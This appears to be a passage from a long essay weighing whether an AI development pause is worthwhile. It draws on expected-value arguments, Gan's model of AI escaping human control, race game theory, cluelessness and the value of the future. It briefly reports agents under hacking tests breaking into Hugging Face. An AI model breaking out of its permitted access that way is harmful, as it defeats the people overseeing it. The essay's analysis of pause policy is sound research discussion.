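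To put this into Shapira's calculation, let u be the value of the AI civilisation as a share of V. Going ahead is then worth (0.5 + 0.5u) × V, because the outcome with a 50% chance that was previously worth almost nothing is now worth u × V. Waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.7 + 0.3u) × V. Waiting remains better unless u is above about 95%, so this objection succeeds on its own only if the AI's civilisation would be nearly as good as ours.

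This point is stronger when combined with the risk of a permanent halt, which would leave the galaxy empty of both humans and machines. If u is one half, the highest acceptable value of n drops from 28% to about 11%. Shapira accepted part of this point when a commenter argued that even a universe run by AIs with alien goals might be very valuable. He replied that someone who considers that a good outcome can use his formula to justify rushing.

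Barnett would trade time for safety at some rates. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in those ten years. If extinction forfeited 10²⁶ dollars, a one-point reduction would be worth 10²⁴ dollars, and refusing the ten-year delay would be absurd. He can refuse it because he doesn't think an AI catastrophe would forfeit V, and because he doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years.

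Another possible reply is to give value less weight the later it comes. Barnett lists a discount rate of about zero among the assumptions behind Bostrom's trade-off between delay and risk. At a rate just above half a per cent a year, a good future that starts 66 years late counts for about 29% less, which is enough to reverse Shapira's verdict. But at the same rate, a life two thousand years from now counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a life today. Someone who rejects astronomical stakes could therefore give this reply, but an accelerationist who has appealed to the next billion years can't.

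Shapira's claim is therefore too strong. He shows that someone who expects a pause to improve the odds substantially, and who thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, should not reject a pause because it would delay benefits. People who dispute either premise may be wrong, but he needs evidence about pauses to show it.

### What speed is worth on its own

An accelerationist could still say that getting to a good future sooner has value, whatever happens to the odds of reaching one. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this idea in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagined a burst of progress that leaves science, technology, moral norms and everything else a year ahead of where they would have been. Since life has generally been getting better, it seems people at every later date would be better off.

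Ord objects that humanity will end one day, and the value of advancing progress by a year depends on what causes the end. If the end has a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun burns out, humanity swaps a year at today's quality of life for an additional year at the final quality, which may be far higher. But if progress itself brings about the end, for example because someone eventually invents a weapon that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year sooner. Humanity then loses a year of its history and gets nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to cutting a good early track from an album whose songs keep improving.

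Suppose humanity has 100 years left, and the value of each year rises steadily from 1 to 10, for a total of about 550. Advancing progress by one year adds about 9 if the end date is fixed, because humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains a year worth about 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, the total falls by 1, because the year worth 1 is lost and no year is added.

Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that this pattern holds for almost any path the future might take. If the end of that path is fixed, a small advance gains roughly the final value per year minus the current value per year, multiplied by the number of years gained. If the end moves with the advance, the advance loses roughly the current value per year multiplied by the same number. Neither formula includes the length of the future.

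So if humanity in the example lasted a million years, nearly all of them at a value of 10, advancing progress by a year would still add only 9, out of a total of about ten million. A longer future makes survival more valuable without changing the value of the advance. Ord estimates that with a million-year future on a high plateau, a one-year advance is roughly as good as improving humanity's chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million. He thinks that improvement in the chance of survival would be much easier to achieve.

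The same formulas work in reverse for delay. If humanity's end comes at a fixed time, a short delay is slightly harmful, but if the delay also postpones the end, it is slightly beneficial, so c could even be negative. These results assume the simplest version of the model. Ord notes that an advance might also let humanity skip some of the danger it would have faced in the missing year, in which case moving faster could be good even if it also brought the end forward.

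Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad, and he leaves open which kind of ending is more likely. His formulas also don't apply directly to an AI pause, because he assumes that every kind of progress shifts together. A pause would hold back one technology while safety research and lawmaking continued, which is why its supporters want it. Ord calls the general idea differential progress and treats it as a separate question. His result weakens the claim that speed is valuable for its own sake, but it doesn't show that a pause would make anyone safer.

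### Where the two sides are not symmetric

A huge V therefore weakens the case of an accelerationist who opposes a pause only because it would delay a good future. That case depends on c, which is tiny for any pause likely to end within a few decades. The larger and longer-lasting he expects the future to be, the more willing he should be to wait for a slight improvement in the odds.

When the two sides disagree about probability, a larger V doesn't favour either. Suppose the chance of a good future is 50% without a pause. A pause advocate thinks a ten-year pause would raise it to 51%, and an accelerationist thinks it would lower it to 49% because the pause might never end. If V is 10²⁶ dollars, each can accuse the other of gambling away an expected 10²⁴ dollars, or ten billion times the world's annual output. Doubling V would double both supposed losses without showing which side is right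 about the effect of a pause.

Someone undecided might give the pause advocate a 60% chance of being right and the accelerationist 40%. She expects a pause to raise the odds by 0.2 percentage points, so she should support it. If she reads more about failed moratoriums and reverses those figures, she should oppose it. The size of V is a strong reason to keep reading, because a mistake could lose so much, but it is no reason to expect one answer over the other.

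The stakes can seem lopsided if one side counts the far future only when that helps its case. In June 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, complained about counting long-run benefits but not long-run costs. With Shapira's figures, someone who counts the 10²⁴ dollars lost through delay, but treats extinction as only eight billion deaths at a million dollars each, will conclude that waiting until 2100 is over a hundred million times worse than killing everyone alive. Pause advocates can make the opposite mistake by counting all the future generations that an AI catastrophe would prevent, while treating a permanent halt as a few decades of slower medical progress.

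## Whether a pause makes a good future more or less likely

Because V is so large, the dispute is about whether p1 exceeds p0 by enough to outweigh the small loss from delay. Someone who can't tell whether p1 is higher or lower than p0 faces sign uncertainty, which is worse than being unsure how much good something will do. A charity that doesn't know whether a vaccine will save a thousand lives or ten thousand should still buy it. But if the vaccine might kill more people than it saves, the charity can't assume that buying more will do more good.

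A pause would give safety researchers and governments more time, but it would also give more time to anyone who refused to stop. Whether it makes a good future more likely depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has yet tried a long pause that would show this.

### Time for safety research

Pause advocates hope that researchers would use the extra time to learn how to keep a superintelligence under control. Sceptics reply that researchers learn about safety mainly by building new models and watching people use them, so a pause would slow progress on safety too.

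In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when the extra time would help. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading lab that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and studying safety. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering until it beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

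He distinguishes two sources of danger. A model that exists can escape control at any time, so the danger from it builds up month by month; he calls this state hazard. Training a stronger model is dangerous too, because nobody knows its properties yet. This step hazard depends on how far capability advances. Safety research reduces both. If g is the speed at which capability is rising and S is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard per month is

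(h + k × g) × e^(−S)

where h measures the danger of the current model and k the danger of each unit of progress. Both rise as models become more capable. A pause sets g to zero and so removes the step hazard, but the current model remains as dangerous as it was.

A pause therefore adds months of exposure to the current model and, in return, makes every later month safer. If the lab afterwards develops AI at its original pace, a short pause lowers the total risk when

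m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of the model the lab already has.

Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, which judges in a worked example that the period would last 18 months at full speed and have a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. It also judges that a strict cap on risk would reduce this probability to 40%. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to have this effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause is well worth having. If the lab also moved its computing power from capability research to safety research, a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

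These figures can't show that a pause would work, because Gan assumed the benefit when he fitted the model to the 40%. He describes the numbers as judgements, not estimates. The model is more useful for finding what would reverse the result.

Slowing down can raise the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it if the slowdown starts late or safety research is unproductive. By about month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the period is left, that further waiting at the usual rate of safety research raises the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule limiting capability research to a small share of the lab's computing would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous model. A rule requiring the lab to do its research with models 21 months out of date would raise it by 16.8 points.

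Gan also tried ten versions of the safety technology, such as one in which research becomes more productive as models improve. A pause that moved computing into safety lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. A cap on monthly hazard lowered it by as much as 74 points in some versions and raised it by as much as 24 in others. Two people who both call for slowing AI down may therefore be proposing policies with opposite effects.

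Within the model, replacing 75% with a much lower figure doesn't change the verdict, because scaling down all the danger shrinks A and w together, but it does shrink the benefit of a pause. If the risk at full speed is 5%, the pause that cut 75% to 40% cuts it to about 2%, a gain of only three percentage points. A modest chance of harm by some other route could cancel that gain.

People also disagree about when to pause. Some would wait until AI reaches human level, because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and could by that point help with safety research. Gan finds some support for waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best 12-month pause begins in month 9 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing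 AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, objects that a later pause would be harder to bring about. Timing would be one difficulty, because capability in Gan's scenario takes 15 months to get halfway and then only three to cover the rest. A government that planned to stop near the end could easily stop too late.

### Time for institutions and warnings

Even if safety researchers made no progress, governments could use a pause to write rules, hire inspectors and negotiate with rival countries. A superintelligence built under those conditions might be safer than one built in a hurry.

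There is better evidence that people want a pause than that governments would carry one out well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, we can't infer from a poll what a legislature would pass. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation, antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, predicts that laws passed in a panic would mostly serve lobbyists and would be bad for both containment and research. Even with a 50% chance of good regulation after an incident, antra argues, there would be a 50% chance of regulation that permanently damaged the prospects for alignment, and few people should want to take that bet.

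The 50% figure is only illustrative, and whether the bet is bad depends on how good the good rules would be and what would happen without any rules. But antra is right that a pause would also give bad institutions time to develop. The other person in the conversation began as a pause advocate and ended up warier, though still in favour of a slowdown planned well in advance.

Slower development would also leave more time for warnings to appear and for people to act on them. One warning came in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and he confirmed that OpenAI had paused training of the models involved. If thousands of companies had already been running the next generation of models, it might have been too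 late to act usefully on the warning.

But people disagree about the lesson. One commentator compared such tests to locking someone in a liquor store and then announcing that he is a violent drunk. On this reading, the break-in shows what a criminal could do with the model but is little evidence of what the model is trying to do. Pause advocates face a further complication, since warnings can only come from models that have been trained. A pause on new models would therefore make warnings more useful but rarer, unless researchers kept testing existing models.

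### Rivals who do not stop

If only careful developers pause, a careless one may build powerful AI first. How much this matters depends on how careless the rival is and how much of the careful developers' lead the pause uses up.

Suppose the leading country has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. Its rival has the other 10% chance and would run a 30% risk. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 88%. Now suppose a pause would halve the leader's risk to 5%. If the rival's chance of winning stays at 10%, the chance of a good outcome rises to 92.5%. But if the pause lets the rival catch up and raises its chance of winning above 28%, the chance of a good outcome falls below 88%, which is worse than not pausing.

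According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Gan treats that year as a deadline and asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that no advance comes more than 12 months late and that the hazard never exceeds about 5% a month. No policy can meet both conditions if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumed. If it is at least 69% as productive, a policy can meet both by having the lab spend a year only on safety, then follow the original development path while putting all spare computing into safety. At 69%, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. The lab's customers would get nothing for 30 months.

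Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so no regulator can currently know whether the promises are compatible. Gan also leaves out the rival's reaction. A rival that speeds up when it sees the leader stop would shorten the deadline.

Roussel and colleagues study that reaction with game theory. In their model, two states each choose to pause, which makes their own development safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. If both states fear losing control of AI much more than they want to win, both pause. If they are nearly tied and the winner takes everything, both race, even though each knows this may end in catastrophe. Under other conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

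Opponents of a pause worry about a case that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leading country is far enough ahead to feel safe and fears catastrophe enough to stop, while the country behind is less afraid and sees its only chance to overtake. This outcome is stable because neither side would do better by changing course alone. A leader might therefore pause for sensible reasons and still let a country that cares less about safety control the future.

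Roussel and colleagues, whose preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, think there is little room for a mutual halt now but that the room is growing as people come to see AI as more dangerous. The polls and open letters they cite show rising concern, but a government may value winning more than its voters do. The model can't be used to tell which of these situations the United States and China are in, because that depends on what each government privately believes about the danger.

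### A jump when the pause ends

Chips would keep getting better and cheaper during most kinds of pause, and so might the methods for training AI. When the pause ended, companies could use everything they had accumulated to train a far more powerful model, skipping the intermediate models on which people might have discovered problems. This is called a compute overhang. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a one-year pause leaves it with four times as much.

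Oddly, the overhang makes a pause look better in Gan's model. When the lab resumes, it gets through the most dangerous stage faster, so it spends less time with each dangerous model. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise it.

This result relies on the assumption that an advance in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. People who worry about overhangs think a rapid series of advances is more dangerous than a slow one, because it leaves less time between one model and the next to notice problems and fix them. Gan acknowledges that his result could fail if they are right, and no experiment has settled the question. A treaty could shrink the overhang by restricting chip production, as some researchers have proposed,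 or by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps.

### Coercive enforcement

Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI could itself cause the kind of loss that a pause is supposed to prevent. If enforcement required a world government with the power to watch everyone's computers, that government might use its power for other things and never give it up.

The danger is probably small for a short pause, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. Inspecting a few hundred data centres would be intrusive for their owners, but it would fall far short of a police state. Gan cites research suggesting that regulators could detect large concentrations of computing power and tell whether companies are using them for training or just for running existing models. Distinguishing safety research from capability research would be harder.

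A longer pause would need more coercion. As training methods improve, a dangerous model takes less computing power to build, so inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller computers. Enforcing the pause might also require stopping scientists from publishing better methods. A two-year pause and a fifty-year pause may therefore have opposite effects on p1, even if both begin with the same treaty.

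Antra doubts that any such regime would last long. A nuclear weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but someone who builds an advanced AI can benefit from it every day while keeping it secret. That makes cheating on an AI treaty more rewarding than cheating on an arms treaty. Antra also expects the threat of regulation to scatter chips into a black market, and expects someone to break a ban on training within three or four years at most. This is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, a long pause would eventually stop only the people who obey the rules.

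### Other dangers in the meantime

A well-behaved superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it would leave humanity exposed to them for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and tends to raise it otherwise.

The right comparison is between the safety gained in a year of waiting and the risk run during that year. Comparing total risks is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can mislead. Even if the risk from AI were 50%, a delay would be useless if nobody learned anything from it. A 5% risk, on the other hand, might be falling so fast that another year of waiting is obviously worthwhile.

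In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits Damon Binder with a model in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the rate at which other dangers accumulate. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if built today, and other dangers have a 0.2% chance each year of destroying civilisation. Waiting one more year is worthwhile if it raises the 80% by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Over 20 years the other dangers add up to about 4%, so waiting that long is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 83.3%.

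Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today in his calculations, but one of his findings also applies to the long run. The longest waits make sense when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. So the claim that safety research is hard can support either a long pause or no pause at all, depending on how hard it is.

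### Whether development would resume

According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom counts permanently giving up superintelligence among the ways a pause could backfire. This is what wolajacy fears will happen if a pause frightens off investors, but Grace expects people to start again before very long.

The two may be closer than they appear. Suppose wolajacy is right about the investors, and the most that anyone will spend on a training run falls to a thousandth of what it is now. By Matthew Barnett's figure, the price of computing halves every two to three years. Ten halvings cut a price about a thousandfold, so today's largest training run would become affordable again in 20 to 30 years, or sooner with better training methods. If the chip industry suffered too and each halving took ten years, the ten halvings would take a century.

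Even a winter that long would reduce V by only a tiny fraction, unless some other disaster came first. Grace has the stronger argument about the cosmic future, although "before very long" may be optimistic.

A political obstacle could last longer than a financial one. Antra thinks politics would make lifting a pause "virtually impossible", and people who expected this would have more reason to evade the pause from the start. This is hard to reconcile with antra's other prediction, that a ban on training would break down within four years. If both were true, careful developers would stay stopped while careless ones carried on, and the long-run danger would come from the cheating rather than from stagnation.

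### If the evidence does not fix the sign

There are no good measurements of how large these influences are, and several could make a good future either more or less likely. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the worst version of this problem, in which the evidence doesn't support even a best guess about an act's overall long-run effect.

In 2000, James Lenman objected to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results, on the grounds that we have almost no idea which of our acts have the best consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman. The act seems obviously good, but the woman turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Small acts alter who meets whom and which children are born, and those children alter everything else. The effects nobody can foresee are much larger than the ones people can.

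The usual answer is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Hilary Greaves showed in 2016 that this answer works in some cases and fails in others. If you help an old woman across the road, you might delay a driver and change which child he conceives that night, and that child might become a tyrant. But you might also cause a tyrant's birth by not helping her. You have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so you can ignore both and help her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

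Complex cluelessness arises when there are definite reasons on each side and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may affect population growth, which may help the economy but may also strain resources. These effects work through different mechanisms, so it would be a coincidence if they balanced exactly.

An AI pause has effects of both kinds. It would change which people are born, and those changes cancel out, as they do for the woman crossing the road. Its other effects don't cancel out in this way. A pause might let a rival catch up, or it might give a researcher time to find a way to control AI, and we have no reason to think that the effects of these on p1 are equal and opposite. Someone can therefore be sure that avoiding extinction is good, assuming the future would be worth having, and still be clueless about whether a pause would avoid it.

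Andreas Mogensen asks in "Maximal Cluelessness" what a person in this position should do. He represents her beliefs by a set of probabilities, one for each way of weighing the evidence that she can't rule out. He applies a rule called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. For example, he compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Malaria nets do far more good in the short run. But if the long-run effects dominate and could go either way, giving to Make-A-Wish will have a higher expected value on some of the probabilities, and the rule permits her to give to either.

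Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that would let us take the long run seriously, acknowledge our deep uncertainty, and still support the usual priorities of effective altruists. Pause advocates and accelerationists who appeal to the cosmic future have the same problem.

### An example with a wide interval

We again set V at 10²⁶ dollars. We assume that a pause might raise the chance of a good future by five percentage points, because safety research succeeds, or lower it by three, because a careless rival gets ahead. For now, we ignore the losses to people alive today.

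Someone with precise probabilities gives the good case 60% and the bad case 40%. She expects a change of

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points

which is worth 1.8 × 10²⁴ dollars. She should support the pause.

A second person has read the same evidence and can say only that the change is between −3 and +5 points. For him, the expected value of a pause is between −3 × 10²⁴ and +5 × 10²⁴ dollars. This interval includes zero, so the maximality rule permits him either to pause or to go ahead. If V were ten billion times larger, both ends of the interval would be ten billion times further from zero, but the interval would still include zero, and the rule would permit both options whatever the value of V.

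A large V can even take away guidance he would otherwise have had. Suppose a long pause costs people alive today 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars, the figure for L in the earlier calculation. If V were only 10¹⁷, a pause could gain at most five per cent of V, or 5 × 10¹⁵, which is less than the loss, so he would know that the pause wasn't worth it. If he counts the cosmic future, V is 10²⁶ and the same loss is far too small to move either end of the interval past zero, so he is clueless about whether the pause is worth it.

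### Best guesses and better evidence

Many people would tell someone who gives a range of probabilities to pick a single number. He has to do something, and whatever he does will make sense only for some probabilities, so he might as well say which ones. Adam Elga argues that refusing to pick a number can mean missing a certain gain. Imagine two bets on the same event. The first loses 10 dollars if the event happens and wins 15 if it doesn't. The second wins 15 dollars if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5 dollars, but a person whose probability for the event covers a wide range may turn down each bet in turn and gain nothing.

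Defenders of ranges reply that she could look ahead and accept both. They can also say that a precise number may imply more confidence than the evidence supports. In the example, the pause breaks even at a 37.5% probability of the good case, so someone who says 38% should support it and someone who says 37% should oppose it. Yet neither could explain why their number is better, even if each had reached it by averaging several wild guesses.

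Another objection to cluelessness is that if nobody can weigh up long-run effects, people should apparently be unsure whether to look before crossing the road. But someone who is hit by a car finds out very soon that it was bad for her, and she needs no theory of the distant future to want to avoid it. People get no such feedback on the long-run effects of an AI policy, so they can be clueless about those effects and still cross the road sensibly.

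Evidence is a better way to settle the question, and it doesn't need to be very good. The second person only needs to know whether the probability of the good case is above or below 37.5%. With a range of 30% to 70%, his expected change ran from −0.6 to +2.6 points, so he couldn't say which option was better. If research lets him rule out everything under 40%, the lowest value becomes +0.2 points, and he should support the pause even though he is still very uncertain.

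Judging by Gan's model, measuring how much safety research reduces the danger, and how well the results carry over to stronger AI models, would narrow the interval more than another estimate of the number of stars. So would a trial of the inspections a treaty would need. Some of this evidence would take a long time to gather, and people have to decide whether to pause before then.

### Whether a pause is easier to undo

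Pause advocates often say that if a pause turns out to be a mistake, governments can lift it and humanity has lost a few years, whereas if not pausing leads to extinction, nobody can correct the mistake. This looks like a way to choose without knowing whether a pause makes a good future more or less likely.

The argument is strong under favourable conditions. If governments would soon find out whether the pause in the earlier example adds five points or subtracts three, and could end a harmful pause before it did any damage, the worst case would be zero instead of −3. A pause would then be worth trying even if it had only a one-in-ten chance of helping, and the second person's range, previously −3 to +5, would become 0 to +5. If governments could undo only 90% of the damage, the worst case would be −0.3, and the pause would break even at about a 6% chance of helping, down from 37.5%.

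But these calculations assume that governments would learn whether the pause was helping, and they might not. Ten years without a disaster could mean that the pause was preventing one, or that there was never going to be one. If researchers still had not found a way to control superintelligence by then, some people would say that the researchers needed more time, and others would say that the pause had failed.

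Governments can't always undo the harm of a pause by lifting it. They can't take back the progress a rival made during it or bring back people killed in an engineered pandemic, and a dictatorship that grew out of enforcement would not end when the treaty expired. These same possibilities make it uncertain whether a pause would make a good future more or less likely. Calling a pause reversible assumes these outcomes are unlikely, so the claim is of little help to someone who can't estimate their probability.

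The argument also treats going ahead as a single irreversible act, when it is a series of small ones. A government that lets development continue for another month can still pause next month, unless that month's progress produces something it can't control or makes a later pause impossible to organise. This may be unlikely early on, but in Gan's scenario it becomes likely quite suddenly, because half of the advance in capability comes in the last three months. A government used to postponing the decision might then wait until it can no longer pause.

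Whether a pause can be reversed therefore depends partly on how governments design it. They could set an end date and require a fresh vote to extend it, keep funding safety research and tests of existing models throughout, and decide beforehand what evidence would lead them to end the pause early. Each of these measures would limit the harm if the pause went badly. An end date has a drawback, however, because rivals would know how long they have to catch up.

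## Whether the long-run future is good, and for whom

If a government knew that a pause would make humanity more likely to survive, it would still need to know whether a long future is worth having. The calculations so far avoided this problem by defining V as the value of a good future, which can't be negative. But a policy that helps humanity survive brings about whatever follows, which could be a billion years of misery. So let V now be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, counting both good and bad futures, and let p0 and p1 be the chances of survival without a pause and with one.

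### When two errors cancel

If we ignore the small losses from delay, a pause is worth (p1 − p0) × V. Either factor could be negative:

| | A pause makes survival more likely (p1 − p0 is positive) | A pause makes survival less likely (p1 − p0 is negative) |
|---|---|---|
| The future is good on average (V is positive) | Pause | Go ahead |
| The future is bad on average (V is negative) | Go ahead | Pause |

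Accelerationists and pause advocates usually assume that the long-run future would be good and argue about whether a pause would help humanity survive to see it. Someone who is wrong about both questions would still favor the right policy. Suppose a pause would help humanity survive and the future would be good. A pessimist who thinks that a pause would hasten extinction, and that extinction would spare our descendants miserable lives, would rightly support the pause, but for two wrong reasons. If she corrected only one of her mistakes, she would oppose it.

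Uncertainty about V also limits what anyone can gain by studying pauses. Someone with a 70% chance of being right about the sign of V, and an independent 70% chance of being right about the effect of a pause, picks the right policy 58% of the time (49% from being right about both and 9% from being wrong about both). If their chance of being right about the sign of V is only 50%, they pick the right policy half the time, even if they know everything about pauses.

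### MacAskill's case for optimism

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that V is probably positive. He thinks the worst possible future would be more bad than the best would be good, but that the best is enough more likely to outweigh it. If the worst were ten times as bad as the best is good, the best would have to be more than ten times as likely for V to be positive.

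His main reason is that people rarely want bad outcomes for their own sake. As he told 80,000 Hours in 2022, some people try hard to do as much good as they can, but history contains hardly any "effective sadists" who try to create as much suffering as possible. He also expects people in a rich future to bargain with each other. If a selfish group wants a vast workforce to build monuments in its honour, altruists could ask it to make the workers happy, and with advanced technology the group would give up very little by agreeing.

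MacAskill also looks at the historical record. Human wellbeing has risen since the Industrial Revolution, and he guesses that the world is getting better even after counting factory farms. But humans account for less than a thousandth of one per cent of all the years that vertebrates have lived, while fish account for about 80%. So whether life has been good so far depends mostly on what it is like to be a fish, and he guesses that this is close to neutral. He calls both kinds of evidence "pretty weak".

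Factory farming is a problem for the argument from intentions. Farmers don't intend to make chickens suffer, but the chickens suffer anyway because the people in charge care more about cheap meat. Good intentions protect only those that powerful people care about. MacAskill distinguishes agents, who can plan and improve their own lives, from beings who can feel but can't control their circumstances. Agents have done well so far, so V depends partly on how many future minds will be able to look after themselves.

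Whether the long-run future is good also depends on moral theory. According to some theories, a new life makes the world better only if it is well above neutral. MacAskill says that on such a theory the history of life so far has been strongly negative, and a huge future of lives barely worth living would be too. Other people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. For them almost any vast future is bad, because somebody in it will surely suffer terribly. They can accept all of Bostrom's figures and draw the opposite conclusion.

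### Whether good intentions last

Critics reply to MacAskill that people's intentions today are weak evidence of what people will want a million years from now. Human kindness depends on the human brain, which our descendants may learn to redesign. Suppose they make themselves less anxious and, as a side effect, slightly more impulsive. Being more impulsive, they might then choose further changes that we would consider reckless. Nobody today could guess what they would want after thousands of such rounds.

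A permanent worldwide ban on such changes might prevent this, but a tyrant could gain control of a government strong enough to enforce it. Stagnation, in which technology stops advancing and people remain much as they are, is easier to predict. If ordinary human lives are worth living, that future is modestly good. So although many accelerationists fear a permanent halt most, it may be the outcome whose value we can estimate most confidently.

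The critics show that we can't rely on our descendants being kind, not that they will be cruel. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, points out that experts' political forecasts are little better than chance beyond about five years, while arguments for the value of the future depend on lives being good on average for 100 million to ten billion years. It argues that if we know nothing about the distant future, we should think good and bad futures equally likely, which makes V zero.

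The preprint applies this to a proposed $250 billion programme to improve healthcare, which earlier researchers expected to reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1%. They counted 10¹⁶ future years of life as lost in an extinction. If V is zero, the only years lost are those remaining to people now alive, about 50 years each for eight billion people, or 4 × 10¹¹ in total. The programme then does less good per dollar than the best global health charities under five of the six estimates of the risk.

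However, a very slight lean towards optimism restores the original conclusion. The preprint finds that the programme beats the charities on most estimates if a good future has a probability of 50.1%. We can see why by supposing that all 10¹⁶ years will be either good or equally bad:

0.501 × 10¹⁶ − 0.499 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹³

If the probability of a good future is 50.1%, the expected value of the future is 2 × 10¹³ years, fifty times the 4 × 10¹¹ years that people now alive would lose. At 49.9% it is −2 × 10¹³ years, and letting humanity die out has the higher expected value. Nobody can tell 50.1% from 49.9% by thinking about the next billion years, and in a larger future an even smaller difference would be decisive. The problem of cluelessness therefore applies to V as well.

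### Making the future better instead of likelier

Pause advocates can avoid some of this difficulty. *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes a reply by Greaves and MacAskill, who point out that if AI is going to shape a long-lasting civilisation whatever we do, we can try to make that civilisation better. This is worth doing even if V is negative, because turning a terrible future into a neutral one is as valuable as improving a neutral one by the same amount.

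MacAskill (2025) develops this idea in *Better Futures*. According to *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, humanity is closer to the best it could do on survival than to the best it could do on flourishing. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would add one percentage point to the expected value (0.1 × 10%), while raising the value achieved from 10% to 20% would add eight (0.8 × 10%).

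The main benefit of a pause might be that it gives people time to think about what kind of future they want, but a pause might also make the future worse. MacAskill expects powerful AI to turn out better if a liberal democracy builds it than if a dictatorship does. A pause that let a dictatorship take the lead could therefore make the future less valuable even if it made humanity more likely to survive.

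### Risk aversion and extinction

Even if V is positive, a cautious person might not want to gamble on it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of a birdwatcher who can visit one of two nature reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species. At the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

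A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows this choice. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives each one the weight

R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

where R represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) is just x, the weights are ordinary probabilities and the theory agrees with expected value. If R(x) is x to the power of 1.5, bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less. Someone with this attitude would regard an even chance of seeing 100 species as about as good as seeing 35 for certain, so she is only moderately cautious.

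Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures for humanity: extinction within a century, a mediocre future, a billion years of bliss, and a billion years of misery. He values bliss at 10¹⁹ units and misery at −10¹⁹, and he makes bliss 100 times as likely as misery (one in 100,000 versus one in ten million). By expected value, reducing the chance of extinction is then well worthwhile, since a reduction of one in 100,000 gains about a billion years of blissful life.

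For the cautious person, the weight of bliss falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the weight of misery rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so misery counts nearly five times as heavily as bliss, although it is far less likely. Preventing extinction makes both more likely. By these weights it does more harm than good, and she should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity.

A larger V doesn't change her preferences, even if we multiply the value of every future by a trillion, perhaps to include space settlement or digital minds. Given her attitude to risk, she would change her mind if the best future were more than about 2.5 times as good as the worst is bad. That might be true if art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give.

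Pettigrew also argues that people who like risk should reach the same conclusion. He imagines a climber leading a group up a mountain, all on one rope. She knows that some of the others would rather turn back than risk a fall. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the cautious. Most people are cautious, and he expects future people to be cautious too. He doesn't say that we should hasten extinction. Many readers will conclude that one of the utilitarian premises must be wrong, but he remains agnostic.

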